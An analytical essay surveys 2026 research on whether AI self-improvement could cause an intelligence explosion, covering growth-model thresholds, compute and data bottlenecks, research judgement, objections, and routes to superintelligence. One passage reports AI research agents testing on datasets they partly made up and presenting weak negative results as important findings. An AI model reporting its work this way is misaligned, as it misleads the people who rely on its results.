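*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two things. The first is AI's ability to make technological improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. The second is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. People often combine the two, talking as if the explosion would begin on the day AI could do all AI research by itself. The paper gives Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that the first leads to the second.

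Full automation would make AI research faster at first, because a company could run far more automated researchers than it could hire human ones. But a single increase in the workforce speeds up progress only once. For progress to keep accelerating, the workforce has to grow faster than the problems get harder, and r may be too low for that.

Forethought considers a case where automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The case with r at 0.7 is not an intelligence explosion by most of the mathematical definitions, but progress would still be very fast that year, and it would start from systems already able to replace AI researchers.

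Acceleration might also start before full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, though that share can shrink towards zero. The tasks depend on each other, so if AI writes code a thousand times faster while people still choose every experiment, their choices soon limit the pace of research. Tadepalli therefore requires both r > 1 and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough to keep those tasks from becoming the bottleneck. The second condition isn't enough alone, because AI that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient only spreads the same compute over more work.

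To estimate the second condition, Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The resulting measure is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, against a threshold of 1.

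This is reassuring only if length is what makes a research task hard to automate. Choosing a promising direction may take an expert ten minutes and still be the last part of research that AI learns to do well.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of input values from their ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli says this does not mean an explosion has a 49% probability, because the ranges were meant to cover the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is. Efficiency was the tighter condition in 80% of draws, which suggests that r is still the more important of the two to measure.

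### Three theories of the threshold

Several 2026 papers examine more generally when the feedback loop takes over, including those by Cunningham and colleagues, Ord, and Burtsev (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026). The papers differ more in their assumptions than in their thresholds.

| | Main assumptions | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Software efficiency raises AI ability, which speeds up research; outside inputs stay fixed | A 1% gain in efficiency must raise the rate of improvement by more than 1% | Probably below the threshold so far, but the loop is getting stronger |
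| Burtsev | Gains return after a delay, and some are lost on the way | The gain that returns must outweigh the added difficulty of research | Amplification can start unnoticed and can be temporary |
| Ord | Improvement comes in separate rounds, whose length can change | For a singularity, rounds must shrink quickly enough towards zero and gains must add up without limit | Growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity |

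Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of all its links. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. After rearrangement, the condition for acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1: the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to AI ability, and the response of AI ability to software efficiency. When AI does all the research in the simple growth model, research effort rises in step with efficiency, so the last two numbers multiply to exactly 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. While people still do much of the work, the product of those two is likely to be below 1.

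They take r to be about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency raises that score by about 4.5 points. By these rough estimates, progress accelerates only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, which roughly doubles it over 4.5 points.

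In practice, each point seems to have raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, and models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefit was close to nothing. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the threshold had not been reached. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising, so the latest models could be much closer to the threshold.

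Their model also allows for a lopsided result. AI might get better and better at the narrow skills that make AI software more efficient, such as optimising code whose speed a computer can check, without improving as quickly at anything else. The loop would accelerate, but abilities that depend on scarce data or slow feedback would not follow. This would be self-sustaining acceleration without an intelligence explosion in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability. (Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more narrowly, for AI ability reaching infinity in finite time.)

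Burtsev borrows an idea from epidemics. A disease spreads when each infected person infects more than one other, and self-improvement amplifies itself when each gain in AI's research ability leads to more than one equal gain in the next cycle. The reproduction number is

R_AI = χ · a / σ

Here a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The denominator, σ (sigma), is the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simple growth model, with none of the benefit lost (χ = 1), a equals λ and σ equals β, so R_AI equals r.

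Adding losses and delay shows that fast progress is not evidence that AI has started to amplify itself, because more money or compute can speed up progress without changing R_AI. Just above the threshold, amplification is so slow at first that it looks like a good year of ordinary progress. If R_AI is 2 and a gain takes six months to return, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research goes on in the meantime.

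Separate companies can also cross the threshold together. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to a gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory in the next cycle and, through published papers and shared tools, a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory would reach the threshold of 1 alone, but their combined gains in each cycle would be 1.1 times those of the previous one. A measurement taken inside only one company would miss this combined growth.

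Burtsev's simulations show how a period of amplification could end. As AI approaches the limit of what a given type of system can do, σ rises and R_AI falls back below 1. In one simulation this happens well before AI reaches the human level, but AI still gets there in about 13 years instead of the 24 it would have needed without feedback. Stronger feedback shortens the next stage even more, cutting the time from human-level AI to superintelligence from 72 years without feedback to less than six months in the most extreme case. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different patterns, and no data yet support any particular value, so these dates have no value as predictions. The general pattern is more informative, with modest feedback bringing human-level AI forward by a few years and shortening the stage after it by decades.

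### Acceleration without a singularity

In the growth model with a fixed r, progress that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. The model raises A to a power, and that leaves no room for anything between ordinary exponential growth and a finite-time singularity. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole power, 1 + λ − β. The first column of the worked example has a value of 1.5 on his definition, and the threshold is still 1.)

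Other equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but still finite at every date. If dA/dt is proportional to A · log A, for example, the growth rate keeps rising slowly as A rises, and A grows doubly exponentially. Ord also gives a simpler example, in which a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Its growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continues, the quantity never reaches infinity.

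Ord's more important point is that real improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time, which he calls the generation time. The r = 2 example reaches infinity at 41 months only because its rounds of improvement are infinitely short. If every round takes at least a month, at most 41 rounds fit into that period, and 41 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Suppose they last half a year, a quarter, an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many fit into one year, so ability would reach infinity even if each round added only the same small amount. Now suppose they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity however large the improvement in each round. Ord proves that a singularity requires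 both that the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and that the gains have an infinite sum.

It is hard to see how any real process could meet the time requirement. Ord expects every kind of loop, even the quickest, to have some minimum time per round. He describes a plausible course in which progress first follows its present exponential, then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress follows a new, much faster exponential and finally levels off.

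I find Ord's curve more convincing than one that heads straight for infinity, but it is less reassuring than it may seem, because its middle could still be an intelligence explosion. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

The distinction between acceleration and a singularity also affects what we can observe. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the scale, and no scale for general intelligence is widely agreed on. A singularity would show up on both ordinary and logarithmic scales, but no measurement over a limited period could confirm that one was coming, because the outcome depends on what happens to the loop later. Ord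 suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, which companies can measure directly.

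## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

The growth model assumes that more AI labour always produces more research. Researchers also need chips for experiments, time to train models, training data, and a sense of which problems are worth working on. A shortage of any of these would weaken the loop, but it would prevent an explosion only if it persisted however capable the AI became. If the shortage eased as AI improved, it would only delay the explosion or make it smaller.

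In a note for METR (2026), two economists from Cunningham's group reviewed the main factors that could slow or stop the feedback loop and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Steps that resist automation

Once AI is fast, further speedup depends mostly on how much of the work it still cannot do. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the rest still takes ten, so the whole project goes about 9 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only to 9.9 times. If the AI instead takes over half of the remaining work at the same 100-fold speed, the overall speedup rises to about 17 times.

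*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, made a similar estimate. When AI could do half the tasks in AI research, the effect would be like doubling the number of researchers, and at 90% it would be like having ten times as many. At 100%, the number of chips would limit the gain, which the essay guessed would be like a roughly hundredfold increase in staff. It also pointed out that AI would not reach human level at every task at once, which would spread the effect over time.

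Both calculations keep the mix of tasks fixed, but real teams change it. If analysing results takes almost no time, a team can analyse ten times as many before a person decides what to do next, which may improve the decision. Many of the tasks are also short. Clark (2026) observed in *Import AI 455* that cleaning data, reading it and launching experiments each take a person a few hours, and AI agents could already do tasks of that length in May.

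Uneven automation could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper almost halves the total cost, but improving it further saves almost nothing. A spurt can also end because what AI is improving has a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to test. A few months of acceleration at one company could therefore come from the parts of the work that are easiest for AI to improve.

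A step in the feedback loop that AI cannot yet do prevents an intelligence explosion only if AI never learns to do it and nobody finds a way to avoid it. Otherwise the loop stalls for a while and then continues.

### Compute for experiments

More automated researchers would produce more ideas, but testing those ideas takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the other 90% went into experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a company that runs more of them has fewer chips left for experiments unless it buys more.

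Economists treat this as a question about substitution. Can a company make up for a shortage of compute by having more researchers, who think harder about each experiment? The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma, unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula). A high value means that one input can largely replace the other. Below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets the pace. With equal weight on the two inputs, a standard formula for research effort is

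R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here L is research labour, E is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L · E. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and compute does not.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
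| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The equal weights are only for illustration, but the pattern holds for any weights. If σ is 0.5, adding a huge number of AI researchers to a fixed supply of chips can at most double research effort, so the feedback loop nearly stops, whereas if σ is 2, adding the same number greatly speeds up research.

Economists usually estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so companies should have shifted strongly towards chips if the two are good substitutes, and kept them in similar proportions if they are poor ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) applies this method to a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of the analysis, labour and compute were substitutes, with σ well above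 1, but in the other they were complements, with σ close to zero.

The two versions measure compute differently. The first uses raw computing power, which has become cheap and plentiful. The second adjusts for the growing size of frontier models by measuring how many experiments at close to full size a company can afford, and each of those has become much more expensive. The first is the better measure if tests on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones. Otherwise, the second is. Most efficiency gains since 2012 were found to depend on models also getting larger, which is a reason to worry that small tests can mislead.

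Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive and suggest how companies could improve on it. The best method would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Most replies to the compute objection are about how much a company can learn from each chip. More efficient training lets the same chips train more test models. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* concedes that superhuman researchers might get more out of each experiment, and might design large models from tests on small ones. The total stock of chips is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a rate of about 3.3 times a year, and their model includes a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more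 compute. They expect this loop to be slower than the software one.

A low σ could therefore prevent an explosion driven by software alone, and it has the clearest mechanism of all the limits in this section. It would not prevent an explosion in which AI also designs better chips and helps manufacture them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip design and chip production as separate loops with longer delays, and argues that a loop that includes chip production would very probably accelerate eventually. Factories take years to build, so a limit on compute could still give people a lot of extra time.

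### The length of training runs

Nobody can use a large model to start the next round of improvement until the model finishes training. Extra chips shorten a training run only up to a point, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The run is therefore a large part of what Ord calls the generation time.

Better software can shorten a training run, but a company that uses it this way gets more rounds of improvement with less improvement in each. Suppose a run takes 96 days and new methods make training eight times as efficient. The company could train the same model as before in 12 days, or use the whole gain to train a better model in 96 days. It could also split the gain, with a 48-day run that achieves four times as much as the old 96-day run did.

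Progress could be extremely fast even if no training run could take less than three months. With four runs a year, each using software four times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 256-fold in a year, compared with roughly threefold a year in recent years. Researchers would have to find those improvements in time for each run, but the length of the runs would not prevent this pace. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through later stages of training or a better scaffold.

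Testing may come to take longer than training in each round. Testing whether a model can answer a question takes minutes, but testing whether an agent can handle a week-long project may take a week, or less if the agent works faster than a person. Training and testing times limit how fast the loop can run, but an explosion lasting a year or two would still be possible.

### Scarce data

Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, and the supply of good text is limited. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* raised the deeper problem that, although human writing can teach a model to do what people do, there is no work by superhuman researchers from which it could learn to do better.

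Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of data because they learn more from the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis which found that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind. If that continues, the feedback loop would itself ease the shortage. AI can also make its own training data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. This works when there is a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a program's tests. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that wherever AI could check its answers and practise thousands of times, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. One of Patel's examples is OpenAI's model solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems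 in mathematics, in 88 hours.

A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop AI from getting better at programming and mathematics. It could still hold back abilities for which the only evidence comes slowly from the outside world, such as running a company or judging which medical treatment will work in ten years' time. The intelligence explosion would then be uneven, with AI strongest at tasks whose results a computer can check.

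### Research judgement

Some parts of AI research are easier to check automatically than others. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, but it is much harder to automate judging whether a question was worth asking, whether an experiment answers it, or whether the team should have given up sooner.

Most tests of AI as a researcher leave this part out, because they give the agent a number to improve. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewers are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

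In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They then asked each paper's original researchers to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agents could not find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access.

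The agents completed all the engineering without help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers. They then tested the ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

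The agents repeatedly asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds their own reviewers never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviews identified problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of designing better experiments. This weakness is more specific than a lack of good ideas, and it might be easier to fix because the systems could already recognise much of what was wrong.

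Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers say the quality was low enough for this not to matter much, and have released most of the material so that others can check. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study is better evidence of which skills were missing in mid-2026 than of how long they will stay missing.

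TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), isolates one part of judgement. It asks a model which of two AI safety research proposals is better and compares the answer with experts' verdicts, so nobody has to carry out the research. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that people would score 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two newer models close to chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

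The rerun is too small to show that the newer models have become worse, because with 92 pairs a model that guessed every time would often score anywhere between 45% and 55%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between 60% and 77%, although the human figure is an estimate. Even so, models that had improved greatly at almost everything else did not clearly improve at this. But experts' opinions of a proposal may not match its results, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers.

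In the essay that Smith quotes, Patel replies that AI research is much like mathematics. He thinks it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields, and that it also produces results that can be checked. Developers can check the final result by seeing whether the new model is better, but they may have to wait months after the decision that mattered, and each check takes a great deal of compute. Training a model on a million mathematical problems takes far less compute than letting it direct a million research programmes.

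Poor judgement also makes a shortage of compute worse. A company with unlimited chips could let its agents try everything and keep what works. When each serious experiment takes a lot of compute, choosing the right one matters more, and the agents in these studies were weakest at making that choice. For now, people can choose for them, which slows the loop without stopping it. Poor judgement would prevent an explosion only if AI had no way to learn better judgement, and neither study gives evidence of that.

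### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Even if AI overcame all these obstacles, each improvement might do too little to help produce the next. Naam (2026) makes this argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Ramez Naam is a technology forecaster and science fiction writer known for predicting how cheap solar power would become. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with nearly any other technology, but he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even with AI doing all the work. He adds that he could well be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

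Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the October sequel, sums it up in two figures: per researcher, OpenAI was using 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. On those figures, each doubling of AI activity brought roughly 7% more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding test results had suggested, and keeping up the pace of progress took exponentially more training and computing time.

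The gap between 124 and 1.6 has more than one possible explanation. The extra tokens may have achieved little. OpenAI may also have lacked the chips to run more experiments, in which case the figures are evidence of a compute bottleneck and not of how useful the AI was. Or the experiments may have gotten better without becoming much more numerous.

Naam's calculation uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough estimate was less pessimistic, at 9% per point of AI ability against a threshold of 15%. That estimate relied on engineers' belief that AI had made them four times as productive. If the gain were only 1.6 times, like the increase in the number of experiments at OpenAI, the same arithmetic would give about 3% per point. That is a fifth of the threshold, the optimistic end of Naam's range. The comparison is rough because the two gains come from different companies and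 may cover different periods. Still, it shows that the result depends heavily on whether one measures how productive engineers feel, what they produce, or what they discover.

A common objection to arguments like Naam's is that the apparent returns depend on how capability is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon, for many of the same models, curves steeply upwards. The index shows sharply diminishing returns when plotted against spending, because each extra point costs a multiple of the one before, but the time horizon may not. Since nobody knows what one unit of intelligence is, neither chart can settle whether spending brings diminishing returns in intelligence itself.

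The objection works against the charts but not against the claim that the loop is too weak. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the scale cancels out when the loop's strength is calculated. If every point on the index became two points, better software would seem to raise AI ability by twice as many points, but each point would seem to help research half as much, so the strength of the whole loop would be the same. A critic of Naam's estimate therefore has to dispute the data on how much AI helps research, and there is now some reason to do so. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but in a November report on Anthropic, which Smith summarises, METR did find one and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

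In the October essay, Naam argues that large groups of agents working in parallel solve problems faster but add much less to the difficulty of the problems that AI can solve, and that this second benefit may soon reach a limit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports figures from Ord that point to a different conclusion. Ord found that ten times as many agents gave three to five times the performance, less than a single agent would have gained from ten times as many tokens. If that ratio held at every scale, which nobody has shown, a million agents would give roughly 700 to 16,000 times the performance of one. Even the three-to-five-fold gain was better than Ord had hoped, and Clark writes that it could make an intelligence explosion more likely. Naam and Ord could both be right, since a loop may run much faster without producing the rare new ideas that it needs.

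In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws on his experience of building models to reach a position similar to Naam's. He expects models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction to grow as they do, because adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and waste. He thinks progress will seem "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, though he still expects momentous and socially destabilising changes within a few years.

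### Philosophical objections

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, argued that intelligence can't be increased in isolation, because what a person can do depends on a body, an education, tools, and a civilisation's knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. A better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. He also argued that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Science produces the tools for doing more science, yet in his view it has progressed at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

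Surroundings matter, but so does the brain, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn physics. Chollet's argument is strongest against a single program improving itself in isolation. It is weaker against a company's AI agents, which start with much of civilisation's written knowledge, use its tools, and add to both. His example of science is also open to dispute, because whether science has progressed steadily depends on how one measures a discovery.

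The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI might improve itself but doubts that the growth would be fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that an explosion requires accelerating growth sustained over a long period, and that Chalmers and others have not adequately supported the extraordinary claim that such growth will occur. Thorstad expects less growth because ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. Large increases in computing power have also often brought only modest gains in performance, as in chess.

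A post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, puts the chess argument mathematically. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth is barely faster than linear, even though every improvement helps with the next. The post's author finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind. The formula is a counterexample to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It is not evidence that machine design follows the formula, and the steady rise in chess ratings is only weak evidence for that, because the ratings are logarithmic.

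Thorstad's point that ideas are getting harder to find is well documented, but falling research productivity alone does not show that returns are too low for the feedback loop to accelerate. Yudkowsky had earlier named the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds. Economists have found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while chip density doubled about twenty times. In the growth model, the returns to research would be around 5, far above the threshold of 1, so an automated version of the same process could still have accelerated even though research productivity fell steeply.

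Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. Estimates of the returns for AI software lie close to the threshold, and economists do not know whether researchers can substitute for compute. Claims that an explosion is nearly certain go well beyond this evidence, and the same uncertainty counts against claims that one is nearly impossible.

Anandi Hattiangadi, another philosopher, goes further. Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute in Stockholm, quotes her in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) as saying that forecasts of AI smarter than people by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build such an AI. If people knew, she argues, they would have done it already. Häggström replies that by the same reasoning, nobody could ever have had grounds to expect any invention before it existed. A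 more direct reply is that developers using machine learning do not specify the operations that make a model good at something. The people who built AlphaZero, for example, could not have explained how to play chess as well as it does.

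## Whether an intelligence explosion requires self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop can die out. Whether an explosion requires RSI depends partly on what one means by an explosion. Even if the loop turned out to be too weak to cause one, AI might still get far beyond human ability without it.

### What the definitions settle

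For Good, the intelligence explosion was the self-improvement loop itself, so it requires self-improvement by definition. Thorstad also includes self-improvement in his definition. He argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will cause a break in human history. His objections therefore don't apply to an AI that overtakes people in some other way.

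Even under a looser definition of an intelligence explosion, such as "self-reinforcing acceleration", there are few ways one could happen without self-improvement. Progress in AI can reinforce itself only if AI contributes to it. The contribution need not be research. AI could earn money that its developer spends on chips, for example, but many people would call that RSI too.

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires self-improvement becomes worth testing if an intelligence explosion is defined only by its result, AI far beyond human ability within a short time. Two other outcomes are easy to confuse with this. Superintelligence could arrive through steady progress over fifteen or twenty years. Or a huge number of AI researchers, no more intelligent than good human ones, could produce decades of technological progress in a few years, including new medicines and weapons.

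Good's argument does not need RSI to produce superintelligence, because people build the first ultraintelligent machine themselves. Yudkowsky's argument does need it, because it starts from a seed AI that must improve itself to become superintelligent.

### More chips and more copies

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, and RSI is only one of them. The others are scaling up, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AI agents. They count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. The pathways can run at the same time and multiply each other's effects, but only scaling has a track record that can be used for forecasting.

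Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply effective compute about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For each copy of an AI system that can run today, there would be enough compute to run more copies than there are people alive.

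Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each working far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence, even though extra copies do not make any one copy more intelligent. Their main question is whether the growth can last long enough. They also describe an "abstraction barrier", where AI that learned from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. A billion copies might then all get stuck at the same point.

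People did most of the research behind the threefold gain in algorithms, so growth this fast does not depend on AI's help. AI now does a growing share of that research, so its contribution will be hard to separate from people's. Even if algorithms stopped improving, the other two trends would multiply compute by about 550,000 in ten years. A steady tenfold gain every year is ordinary exponential growth, not acceleration, but it could still take AI from the human level to well beyond it within a few years.

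### One human discovery

Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes a much more sudden route in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, and expects somebody to discover a simpler and far more powerful learning algorithm instead. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain, because its design is compact enough to fit in the genome, and people with that same design invented farming, science and computers.

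Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system to the human level. He also guesses that getting from a version clearly relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research, allows millions of person-years for the same step. He expects the step to take two years at most, and possibly no time if a single training run passes both points.

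He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

In the usual account of RSI, improving AI gets steadily harder, but AI supplies effort that grows even faster. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once somebody has the right algorithm, so an ordinary human team could do the remaining work. AI would probably begin to improve itself before that work was finished, but this would only shorten a period that was already short. He compares this with AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it.

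An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that researchers have spent decades failing to work out how the human cortex learns. Genewein and colleagues also object that the advantages of a new approach may show up only at large scale, after much investment and engineering, in which case 30 person-years and a graphics card would be far too little.

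An AI might also make the discovery. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. This partly supports Byrnes, because the field had overlooked an algorithm that disproved one of its main assumptions. But it counts against his expectation that people will find the next learning algorithm, using language models only as tools. If an AI found that algorithm, the discovery would itself be a step of RSI.

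The brain is good evidence that better learning algorithms are possible, but much weaker evidence that the first useful version would be a few months' work away from superintelligence. Byrnes presents his figures as guesses. If he is right, AI could far surpass people almost at once, without a self-reinforcing cycle of improvement.

### Many systems working together

Organisations regularly do things that none of their members could do alone, and groups of AI agents would have some advantages over groups of people. For example, copies of one model can exchange information very quickly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Fully automated companies might then solve problems that no single agent could.

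A larger group is not automatically a more intelligent one. *Superminds Test* (2026) proposes a minimal test of collective intelligence. If fᵢ(x) is the result that agent i gets alone on task x, and g is the result that the group gets, then the group is collectively intelligent when

g > max fᵢ(x)

The group has to outperform its best member, and neither adding agents nor improving each one guarantees this. A million agents that never read each other's work are equivalent to a million separate agents, however capable each one is.

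Research on human groups supports the same conclusion. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) cites a finding that a group's intelligence was almost unrelated to its members' average IQ. It depended more on how evenly they took turns in conversation and how well they read one another. The paper itself studies a case in which competent AI agents failed to become collectively intelligent, and it attributes the failure to the structure of their interactions.

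The task matters too. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on every move with advice from four expert players. Finding a chess move is hard to divide among thousands of people, while checking a million chemical compounds is easy. Groups of agents will probably become superhuman first at work that is easy to divide, and nobody yet knows how much of AI research, or of science generally, is like that.

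Some writers expect the group to include people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI can't learn much about the world beyond the data it already has by working on itself. It considers a network of billions of people and their technologies a more likely source of greater intelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) claims that the explosion "is already here", in models that debate with themselves and in people who work alongside AI. This uses "intelligence explosion" in a different sense, one that requires neither RSI nor AI far beyond human ability.

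### Thirty small improvements

Turchin tries to show by calculation that recursion is unnecessary. He counts about 30 levels and sublevels on which an AI could improve itself, including its chips, learning methods and code. He assumes that recursion adds nothing, that each level yields a single doubling before it plateaus, and that the gains multiply. Thirty doublings make 2³⁰, or slightly more than a billion. An AI that started at the human level would then equal a billion people, which he calls a weak form of superintelligence.

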